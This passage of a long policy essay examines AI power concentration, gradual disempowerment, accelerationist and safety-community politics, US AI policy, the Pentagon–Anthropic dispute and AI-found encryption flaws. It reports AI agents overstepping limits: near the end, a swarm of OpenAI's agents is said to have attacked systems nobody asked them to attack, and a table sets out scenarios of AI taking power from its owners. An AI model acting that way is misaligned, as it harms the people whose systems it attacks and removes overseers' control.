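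The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, so it can't be set directly against an estimate of AI takeover. But the two fit together. Call the chance of solving alignment *a*, and suppose that failing to solve it always means losing control:

chance of rule by a few = 0.23 × a

chance of losing control = 1 − a

The two risks are equal when *a*, the chance that alignment is solved, is 1/1.23, or about 81%. Someone who accepts the 23% estimate should fear a tiny ruling group more than rogue AI only if they think *a* is higher than that. If only half of alignment failures led to losing control, the threshold would be about 68%. The 23% excludes larger ruling groups, such as a party with thousands of members, so a broader definition of tyranny would lower both thresholds. Verdon has never given a number for *a*, and his ranking of the dangers requires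 a high one.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the world could go badly even if nobody plots to take power and no single AI dominates. They think governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because governments and markets need people. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, so companies make what workers want. States need taxpayers and soldiers, so they build schools and extend rights. This protection is easy to overlook because no modern economy or state has ever been able to do without people.

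Workers in the United States have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, people will earn little from work. Suppose an economy grows from $100 to $500 while the part that people spend falls from 70% to 20%. People are richer, with $100 to spend instead of $70, but most of the economy now serves somebody else's demand. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the share fell to 5%, people would have only $25, and they would be bidding against AI companies for land and energy. In this absolute form of disempowerment, they might struggle to afford necessities even while the economy boomed.

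States could drift in a similar way. American income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of federal revenue. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with machines for its army and police, would have much less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Culture would change too, since AI can write songs, run news feeds and keep lonely people company. Ideologies that ruined their believers used to die out with them, but one that AI systems spread can survive without healthy human followers.

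The authors expect the three to reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers would use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, making it easier to replace more workers. They say aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

This is a direct challenge to Verdon because, in this argument, the competition he relies on as a safeguard causes the harm. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't, so people would lose influence even if there were ten thousand AI companies, all with open weights. Verdon told Fridman that AI will stay friendly because people pay for the AI that is useful to them. That works as long as people have most of the money, and their money comes mainly from work. Once AI companies do most of the buying, the market will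 favour AI that is useful to AI companies.

An accelerationist could answer that people should own shares in AI companies, or a rack of chips at home, so that they still have an income when wages vanish. Verdon's Second Amendment for compute would spread some of that ownership. Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income might keep people comfortable. They are less hopeful that people would keep their influence, because owners would also face pressure to let AI make the investment decisions, and those who refused would fall behind.

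Their account probably overstates how much pressure competition puts on companies. Many inefficient companies survive for decades, and a law that binds every company removes the competitive disadvantage of behaving well. Factories that refused to employ children lost out to those that did until governments banned the practice. That remedy is regulation, though, which is harder when the competitor is in another country. Some oil states with little need of their citizens' taxes have become harsh autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one. Elections can therefore outlast a state's financial need for its voters, though Norway still needs its citizens to run the country.

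*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. It is fair to question this assumption, because millions of people who had lost their jobs would still have votes for some time and might well use them to stop the data centres. It is less clear whether they would act early enough. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that most people have an interest in preventing concentrated power but may lose the ability to understand what is happening, especially if AI progress is very fast.

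### Ngo's criticism of the safety community

Safety advocates have also had to consider whether they are gathering too much power themselves. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (July 2024), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants, and keeping research and model weights from the public.

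Ngo thought there were good reasons for some of this. People who believe that a catastrophe is close, and that the rest of the world will react too late, naturally want a central plan. But outsiders can't see their motives, only a group gaining power. They push back even when the group's arguments are sound, because people seeking power often have arguments that seem sound. He listed an accelerationist movement built around open source as one example of this pushback.

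In the discussion that followed, Ngo went further and suggested that safety advocates' hostility to open source may have been the biggest reason e/acc grew from a group of anonymous Twitter accounts into a political force. He mentioned flags on which accelerationists dared the government to come and take their chips, and libertarians who had moved towards e/acc because they opposed SB 1047. Another participant objected that people who want AI as fast as possible would have fought any serious rule. Ngo conceded that he had no evidence he could easily show. The dates are consistent with both views, since e/acc started ten months before the pause letter but its famous investors joined after Altman's licensing proposal.

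Ngo recommended work the public would see as legitimate, such as informing people or designing checks on concentrated power. He also recommended getting competent people into important jobs, even if they aren't especially worried about AI risk. He wanted safety advocates to stop thinking they must "ensure" a good outcome, since that mindset leads to controlling anyone who might spoil the plan. He said that someone who expects disaster to come from a big laboratory or a government should basically ignore open source, because fighting over it could turn people against the more important rules.

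He got several kinds of reply:

- Some readers didn't think that power was what provoked people. Goldman Sachs and the Gates Foundation have plenty of it, they said, and the backlash against AI safety came from broken norms, such as the crimes at FTX, the crypto exchange whose founder had funded effective altruism. Ngo answered that many people do distrust the Gates Foundation.
- A commenter on *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* drew the opposite lesson and wanted the community to get better at winning power struggles, at least to some degree.
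- A later reviewer on LessWrong gave the essay a score of zero, arguing that any issue this prominent becomes polarized under the American electoral system, however politely its advocates behave.

In a separate discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mike Levine argued that safety advocates' pursuit of influence had only activated opposition that already existed among companies with money at stake and people who dislike any oversight. That is plausible given the sums involved. But it doesn't really answer Ngo, because a movement that has opponents from the start can still drive more people to join them. Ngo was also describing a drawback of seeking power, and he said plainly that nobody achieves anything without seeking some.

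### The safety community's own case against regulation

The July 2023 LessWrong post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes arguments that sound accelerationist, but its purpose is to prevent extinction. It consists of four short stories, which the author presents as archetypes, not predictions.

In one scenario, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has undiscovered dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to stop looking and work only on its trouble recognizing people with facial tattoos, because that is what the regulator checks. The author compares this to the ethics committees that approve research on human subjects. In another, a small team asks for computing power to study how models work. The regulator refuses, while approving huge requests from defence contractors and the leading laboratories, which know how to fill in the forms. In the third,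 the United States bans most AI after a frightening film. The research moves to China, India and elsewhere, and a few years later the same danger returns in places that care less about safety.

The last story is the closest to Andreessen's. Congress requires a licence for models trained with a lot of compute, which outlaws useful open models, and everyone has to buy AI from a few giants. Their profits double and they end up running the country. Darren, a character who used to work on open source AI, complains that the giants got a monopoly as a reward for promising to make everything safe, although they were the ones trying to build something godlike. Someone worried about extinction would see the monopoly as dangerous as well as unfair, because it gives money to the companies most likely to cause the disaster.

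In the story, open source is banned in 2025. That didn't happen, and in 2026 the White House decided to exempt American open models from its testing. The story about misdirected effort seems the most realistic of the four, since any regulator has to check things it can measure.

A reader replied that aircraft manufacturing has several of these problems, but that flying is still safer with regulation than without it. The author answered that people broadly agree on what makes a plane safe but disagree wildly about AI, so a law might lock in the views of whoever won the political fight. Another LessWrong post, *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, predicted that companies would pass off a new, more dangerous model as a small update to avoid certifying it again, and cited the Boeing 737 MAX 8. Two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. But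 regulators then grounded the plane for well over a year, which no one could do with an AI model whose weights were already public.

In the comments on *AI regulation is unsafe*, another LessWrong post, a defender of regulation said that everyone knows it often misfires but that a world without it is even more doomed. Ngo replied that he had seen very little writing from its supporters on how regulatory capture could itself make extinction more likely. Some supporters have since weighed the costs more openly. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, which favors an international ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, devotes a whole part to the downsides of lighter rules. Ngo's complaint still mostly holds, because a list of downsides doesn't explain how to design a regulator that resists capture.

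### Where safety advocates and accelerationists agree and part

Both sides think that a permanent dictatorship built on AI would be a catastrophe, that good leaders can be corrupted or replaced, and that a single government AI project would be dangerous. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would accept such a project if other risks made it necessary, and Verdon wouldn't. Their differences are easier to see if control of AI and ownership of AI are kept apart:

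| | A few people have powerful AI | Many people have it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what its owners want | A coup, or permanent rule by the owners | Terrorist attacks, or slow loss of influence through competition |
| AI does not | AI takes power from the owners | AI takes power, from more possible starting points |

Verdon worries mostly about the top left quadrant and thinks the top right is safe. Safety advocates think something can go wrong in all four. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the milder claim that neither concentrated nor widely shared AI is automatically safe. It adds that concentration alone doesn't establish that a catastrophe would follow, and that such an argument must also explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail.

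The two sides disagree first about the bottom row of the table, which Verdon considers unlikely. They also disagree about whether competition keeps people in charge when people no longer do most of the work. A third disagreement is about whether a big lead would appear without government help. Naam thinks frontier AI has no natural monopolies, and Cotra agrees that the top few companies are very close at the moment. But she and researchers at Forethought worry that a small lead could grow once AI does most of the research.

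The last disagreement is about which mistake people could undo. A safety advocate would say that a legislature can repeal a bad licensing law, while nobody can recall published weights. An accelerationist would answer that the legislature might not be able to repeal anything if the regulator and its favoured companies had the only strong AI. The accelerationist's worry depends on how large the gap between licensed and unlicensed AI becomes. A reporting rule that leaves everyone free to build would create a far smaller gap than a licence would.

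## Accelerationists divided over the state

Accelerationists find it easy to oppose government licensing. But since January 2025 the American government has mostly helped AI companies, with public land, faster permits, contracts, and diplomats who promote their products abroad. Many accelerationists welcomed this help, although it also ties the companies more closely to the state.

Verdon has taken both sides. In June 2026 he told Manifold that the state and the AI laboratories should stay separate, and that governments are the last people he wants in charge of AI. In the same interview he said "I'm aligned with the current admin" and praised its AI policy for leaning towards deregulation. These views are compatible while the government mainly leaves the industry alone, but much harder to reconcile once it chooses partners and gives them orders.

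### The case for American dominance

Andreessen held both ideas from the start. In a 2023 essay, he accused chief executives of wanting a government-blessed cartel and also called a Chinese victory in AI "the single greatest risk of AI". He proposed following Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose."

People who make this case first argue that China won't stop developing AI. Its government announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and DeepSeek's R1 showed how close Chinese companies could come to the lead despite American limits on chip exports. Verdon agrees, and told Manifold that even if the United States and China signed a deal to pause, they would secretly carry on because "there's too much upside".

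They argue that if some country is going to lead in AI, it should be the freest one that can. Whoever has the best AI will probably have the best weapons and surveillance, and will supply the assistants that much of the world relies on for information. China already requires its chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre.

Private companies can't do everything needed to lead in AI. A large data centre needs as much electricity as a city, and China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Only governments can open federal land, shorten environmental reviews or negotiate with foreign ministries. The state has also been a useful customer before. In the early 1960s the Pentagon and NASA bought most of the integrated circuits that American companies made, which helped make chips cheap enough for everyone else, and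 the industry that followed was fiercely competitive.

Steve Hsu got Verdon, a founder of e/acc, to accept a version of the argument. He asked Verdon to imagine a world split between a region that slows AI down and one that does not restrict it, and suggested that the slow region would become irrelevant. Verdon agreed that it would get "faded out". If both regions started at the same level, and AI capability doubled every year in one and every two years in the other, the first would be 32 times as capable after a decade.

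The argument that China won't stop is a strong reason against a long unilateral pause, but a much weaker reason to reject every rule. If American laboratories were six months ahead, a year-long pause that China ignored would put them six months behind. A 30-day government check on each model before release, while research continued, would leave them about five months ahead in what the public can use.

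### Why support from the state could build a cartel

Libertarians object that a government can't hand out scarce things without choosing who gets them. Only a few companies can fill a gigawatt data centre or satisfy a military security review, so those companies receive most of the help. They come to depend on land, permits and contracts that officials can take away if a company displeases them, which gives the companies a reason to keep officials friendly.

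Something similar has happened with chips. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China. A government that earns money from a company's sales has a reason to protect those sales. In his Techdirt essay attacking e/acc, Mike Brock says the Trump administration used tariffs to push other countries into accepting Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. He calls this a fusion of technological and political power.

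Verdon gave Manifold a reason to expect the government to handle such power badly. He said companies with dysfunctional cultures die out, while bad governments are much harder to remove, so governments adapt more slowly and tend to make worse policy. On that view, tying the laboratories to the state would expose them to its mistakes.

Verdon's newer argument about gaps in capability causes a deeper problem for the dominance camp, because if the greatest danger is one company or country pulling far ahead, American dominance is an example of it. Verdon told Hsu that merging states with laboratories would give each country its own hyper-powerful AI, and that competition between them could lead to big wars. He would prefer many AIs spread widely enough that no two giants have a reason to clash. A supporter of dominance can answer that a gap favouring an accountable democracy is safer than one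 favouring a dictatorship. That is reasonable, but it relies on the democracy staying accountable while it leads.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast popular with AI researchers, objects on similar grounds. He writes that the reason to want America to win is to let free societies defend themselves, and that winning loses its point if the winning government doesn't accept that a company can be truly private.

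Accelerationists who support the administration reply that deregulation lowers barriers for startups as well as large companies, and that a government with several suppliers isn't running a cartel. Both replies have some merit, but whether they are enough depends on what the government has done.

### What Biden's officials told Andreessen

Many of these accelerationists say they turned to Trump because the previous administration was building the cartel. Their best-known evidence is a story Andreessen told Bari Weiss on her podcast *Honestly* in December 2024. He said that he and his partner Ben Horowitz had met Biden officials in Washington that spring, and that the officials told them not to fund AI startups because the government wouldn't allow the startups to succeed. By his account, the officials said two or three large companies would work closely with the state, which would protect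 them from competition and dictate what they did.

Andreessen said he had objected that the mathematics behind AI was already public. By his account, the officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics of AI. He and Horowitz endorsed Trump that July.

The historical part of Andreessen's account is plausible, because since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it. The rest is hard to check because he told Weiss he was paraphrasing, former Biden officials have disputed his account, and no transcript of the meetings is public.

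But the administration's published policy mostly supported competition and open weights. Biden's October 2023 order told agencies to stop dominant firms from disadvantaging competitors. In July 2024, two months after the meetings Andreessen described, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights for the time being, but wanted officials to monitor the risks and be ready to act. In its last days, however, the administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy and controlling exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted open weights, but an accelerationist could fairly see it as a step towards the centralized control Andreessen feared.

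The story may accurately report what some officials said, but it isn't good evidence of what the government had decided to do.

### Federal AI policy since 2025

Trump announced his AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its three signatories were Sacks, then the White House AI czar; Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Accelerationists had wanted many of its more than 90 recommendations. Officials wrote that open models have "geostrategic value" because the world's businesses and universities may standardize on them, and that developers should decide whether to release their models openly. They also recommended cheaper access to computing power for startups and academics, and faster permits for data centres.

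Other recommendations would give the state more control. The Defense Department would negotiate priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency, and officials would explore ways to verify the location of advanced chips to stop smuggling. An accompanying order restricted federal agencies to language models that meet the government's standard of ideological neutrality. Developers that want federal business now have to consider how officials will judge their models' politics, although the government, like any customer, may choose what it buys. Verdon told Manifold that he wants to extend First Amendment protection to speech by AI, so that no central authority can prescribe what people think.

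The Genesis Mission followed in November 2025. Trump ordered the Department of Energy to join its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for training AI models and running automated research, and compared the effort's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. By the end of the year the department had agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI. The companies keep their own models and continue to compete, so the mission is closer to a research partnership than to the nationalized AI that the Manhattan Project comparison suggests, although the largest laboratories all joined.

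| Policy | How it could spread control of AI | How it could concentrate control |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights in the Action Plan | More people can run and change models | Officials value open models as a tool of American influence |
| Land and permits | More companies can build data centres | Few companies can use the largest sites |
| Federal purchasing | Agencies can buy from rivals | Companies adapt models to suit officials |
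| Genesis Mission | Scientists gain access to computing power | The leading laboratories work more closely with the state |
| Overriding state AI laws | Small developers face fewer rules | Washington makes the decisions for every state |

Accelerationists conflict most clearly with their own principles over federal efforts to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states with laws they considered burdensome.

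Given his love of variance, Verdon ought to favour letting states try different rules and copy the ones that worked. The usual accelerationist answer is that AI doesn't stay inside state borders. A developer that releases one model nationwide has to satisfy the strictest big state, so California's rules end up applying in Texas. a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* also objects that many of the more than 1,000 AI bills states had introduced in a single year would regulate how developers build models rather than how people misuse them. The argument about state borders is persuasive for certain technical requirements, but less so for rules on how a state's own police or schools use AI, which can easily differ between states.

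Accelerationists also went into electoral politics. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, received money from Andreessen's firm and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Klein (2026), in *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?*, interviewed one of its targets, a New York legislator who wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and was running for Congress. The fund's backers say they want one national framework. Their partnership joins Andreessen, the best-known critic of incumbents, with an incumbent's president, which fits poorly with accounts of AI politics as startups against giants.

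In August 2026, after he had left the czar's job, Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). That month the administration showed companies its framework for testing models before release and decided to keep it private. Techdirt called this a worse version of Biden's 2023 arrangement, which venture capitalists had treated as an attack on innovation. The comparison seems fair on procedure, because Biden published his reporting threshold and a startup could work out that it was far below it. Trump's version is easier on small American developers, though, because of its open-model exemption.

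### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A harder test came in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, to be available for "all lawful use", as a Hoover Institution summary of a discussion of the case put it. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

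The political scientist Yascha Mounk said that looking for another supplier would have been normal. But the designation, which the government usually reserves for companies like Huawei, also pressures other military contractors to stop using the supplier. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth up to $200 million over two years, less than 1% of the company's annual revenue at the time. Being unable to sell to anyone who sold to the Pentagon was a much larger threat.

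Patel thought the threat might fail in the long run. He argued that if AI becomes essential to every business, most technology companies forced to choose between their AI supplier and a small military contract would drop the contract. The Pentagon would then have to threaten every company that refused its terms.

People who generally want faster AI disagreed about the case:

- Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, sided with the Pentagon and asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military.
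- Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Action Plan while working at the White House, called the designation "attempted corporate murder".
- Buterin said he would think much more highly of Anthropic if it refused to back down and accepted the consequences.
- Verdon said that Anthropic had lost control of its own model, which the military had used for warfare against the company's wishes, and cited this as a case of centralized AI backfiring on its makers.

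Luckey's question is serious because a company that could veto military operations would itself be a concentrated, unelected power, which is what Verdon fears from Anthropic. But a supplier that refuses a contract doesn't control the army, which could and did buy from others. Luckey's argument supports changing suppliers, but it doesn't show why the government should also discourage private companies from dealing with the one that refused.

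Ball's view is useful because he doesn't want early AI regulation either. He told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that a democratic government is "meant to be reactive". He also worries about imbalances of power if AI companies reach "$50 trillion market caps". So he can see why a government might fear such companies and still think this was the wrong way to restrain one.

Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* compared the case with Murthy v. Missouri, in which conservatives accused the Biden administration of illegally pressing social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed that case in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. To be consistent, anyone who thought private pressure from Biden's officials was censorship ought to be troubled by public punishment from Trump's.

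In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld another version, made under a different law, by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic had said in court filings that it couldn't alter or switch off Claude inside classified systems. In October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

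Accelerationists could draw two conclusions from the majority's reasoning. The first is that the Pentagon should use open models, because nobody outside can change weights it holds on its own machines. The second, less comfortable for them, is that an official who disliked any closed AI supplier's terms could describe it as the same kind of risk, because every such supplier influences its models through training and updates. Companies would then have a reason to agree to whatever the government wanted before a dispute began, which would bring them and the state closer together without any new AI law.

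### The shutdown Verdon blamed on Anthropic

Verdon conflated the Pentagon dispute with the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a separate action by a different route. According to a Reuters report quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026), officials had ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals without giving specific details of their security concern. Everyone lost access because Anthropic had no way to let in only Americans, according to an account cited by the journalist Mathew Ingram.

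The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #173* that officials had heard about the jailbreak from Amazon and complained that Amodei didn't take it seriously enough when they called. Amazon sells its own AI models but is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had little to gain from the outcome. Even so, accelerationists have reason to worry about a system in which one AI company's tip can lead officials to switch off another's product over a weekend.

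Verdon mainly blamed Anthropic for concentrating on hacking. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) gives his view some support. Five in every 1,000 words in Anthropic's statements that year were about risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 in OpenAI's. Critics said Anthropic's warnings had helped cause the ban. A word count can't show what persuaded officials, though, and the public could rely less on a company that stayed quiet about a dangerous ability.

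The equally strong models he wanted from OpenAI and xAI would have given customers an alternative, but they wouldn't have stopped the government, because the same order would work on any closed American developer. Verdon is also Canadian and told Manifold he is still working towards American citizenship, so an order against all foreign nationals, read literally, covered him.

### The NSA and the mathematics of encryption

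The National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, became part of the dispute in December 2026. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because officials feared China might steal it.

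In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption that internet users rely on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. They don't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings, and were moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, but they did not announce a pause.

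The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that officials are also considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on how commercial AI users can search for weak algorithms. The United States normally gives clearances only to its citizens, so requiring them would exclude many researchers in American laboratories from that work.

This resembles Andreessen's story from 2024 more closely than anything the Biden administration did in public. A few large companies know something about mathematics that could endanger everyone's secrets, and a government agency is asking them to stop work on it and considering who may continue. Andreessen backed the administration making the request. But the request concerns one branch of mathematics with an obvious use in attacks, while he described officials threatening the mathematics of AI in general.

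The story broke only days before VandeHei's article, so accelerationists' earlier statements are a better guide to their views than their first reactions. Six months earlier, Verdon had told Manifold that controlling AI would mean having to "ban whole branches of knowledge", which he called a very dangerous precedent. By that standard he should oppose clearances for mathematicians. Supporters of national dominance have a good reason to accept them, because a working attack on encryption is one of the closest things in mathematics to a weapon.

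The NSA has tried to limit the publication of research before. In the late 1970s it worried that university cryptographers were publishing too much, and in the early 1980s it persuaded many of them to submit papers for voluntary review. Public research flourished anyway and produced much of the cryptography that now protects online banking. The agency's secrecy has also failed badly. For years it kept quiet about a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it used for spying. Somebody stole its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in 2017. Within weeks, criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

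*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research. She wrote that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies similarly said in their statement that American laboratories aren't the only ones. If a Chinese laboratory is close to the same result, a pause in California mainly delays the people who would warn everybody else.

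A short delay before publishing is still good practice. Security researchers who find a flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. They set a deadline because a company with unlimited time might never fix it. The NSA's request has no public deadline, and the agency, which would decide when to end the delay, also spies on people who use the old encryption.

The request may also be part of a wider government review of unreleased models. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines these models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected several or pulled them back. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thought the government's handling of the encryption problem was smart. If his report is right, the United States already has something close to the approval system that Sacks mocked, with less scrutiny than a DMV,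 which publishes the rules of its driving test. Startups can't challenge a standard they have never seen, while large laboratories can call the officials who apply it. This gives the laboratories the kind of advantage over newcomers that accelerationists warned a licensing law would create.

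## What AI companies have asked governments to do

Accelerationists suspect that the leading laboratories wanted this kind of advantage all along and used safety as the excuse. Anyone can check part of that suspicion against the companies' testimony, letters to governors, lobbying reports and published proposals. If the incumbents are behind safety regulation, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic should have spent the last few years asking for binding rules while their challengers' investors opposed those rules. Some of that happened, but the incumbents mostly opposed the rules too.

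### Positions from 2023 to 2025

Altman's May 2023 proposal to the Senate came closest to what the accusers describe. He suggested an agency that would license AI work above some level of capability and could revoke those licences. He added that the scheme shouldn't slow down small startups or open source projects. At the time, such a threshold would have exempted almost everyone except OpenAI and a few companies of its size, but any newcomer would have needed a licence at about the time it became a serious competitor.

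OpenAI didn't ask for government approval of AI models for long. In June 2023 Time magazine reported that it had been urging European officials not to treat general-purpose models like its own as high-risk under the AI Act. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government, not the state, should regulate frontier AI. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to override state AI laws, and offered voluntary cooperation with federal testers in return. That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release, which was very similar to what he had proposed two years earlier, would be disastrous for America's lead.

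The five companies took these positions on the main American disputes:

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal override of state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Asked for it |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Opposed the ten-year ban on state laws |
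| Google | Opposed it | Stayed fairly quiet while its trade groups objected | Asked for it |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step | Lobbied for the ten-year ban |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Objected that it regulates how developers build AI | Campaigned for it |

By Andreessen's account, Google and Andreessen Horowitz should be opponents, but they took much the same side in all three disputes. Anthropic was the exception, though it also wanted SB 1047 to be weaker. It asked legislators to drop a new state agency from the bill and to limit enforcement actions taken before any harm had occurred, which a company hoping to capture a regulator would be unlikely to request.

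OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House gives the accusers stronger evidence. The company described DeepSeek as controlled by the Chinese state and asked officials to consider bans on Chinese-made models. OpenAI cited security, and Chinese AI does raise real security questions, but a ban would also have removed some of OpenAI's cheapest competitors.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper that opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. It argues that large firms have more often exploited rules that already existed. Accelerationists should therefore worry more about who learns to use a safety law after it passes than about who asks for it.

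For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a more systematic study of capture, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande asked 17 experts on American AI policy what outcomes would count as regulatory capture, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials think about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, ordinary advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10.

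Seventeen interviews can't show how often capture happens, and AI policy experts may be more inclined than others to think AI has too little regulation. But the companies' behaviour in the table fits the experts' worry better than Andreessen's.

In 2026 OpenAI moved back towards federal oversight, publishing a framework that would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests frontier models, and require evaluations of severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined what it would take to make the framework work. It objected that OpenAI had presented the obligations as a list, when they need to be introduced in order and depend on prerequisites the framework doesn't state. For example, nobody can audit a company against a standard that doesn't exist yet, so a law could look strict for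 years while requiring little.

### What they spent

According to the quarterly lobbying reports that companies must file with Congress, OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2024, the year of SB 1047, Meta spent about $24 million and Google's parent company, Alphabet, about $15 million. Together they spent roughly 16 times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, the two laboratories that talked most about catastrophe. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million, while Meta spent about $26 million. Andreessen Horowitz's own lobbying spending is in the low millions.

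These figures are a rough guide at best. Each quarter, a company reports one total and a list of subjects, so outsiders can't tell how much of Meta's money went to AI rather than privacy, tax or antitrust. The reports also leave out election spending and lobbying in the states, where much of the fight over AI has taken place.

Election spending now exceeds lobbying spending. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, to counter Leading the Future, a fund supported by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That donation was about five times what Anthropic had spent on federal lobbying in the previous three years combined. An accelerationist can fairly say that one incumbent is now paying for regulation, but Brockman and Meta, which has its own funds for state elections, are paying to stop much of it.

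### Amodei's pacing plan

Anthropic asked for more in 2026 than any of the other four companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared legislators' slowness to that of Treebeard, the Lord of the Rings character who takes all day to say hello. He wanted Trump's executive order to go further and require tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month showed that such powers could also be used against Anthropic.

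Then in September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which would need government support because parts of it are legally difficult.
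3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said he changed course because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how stronger ones go wrong. He argued that an extra year or two of study could now greatly reduce the risk.

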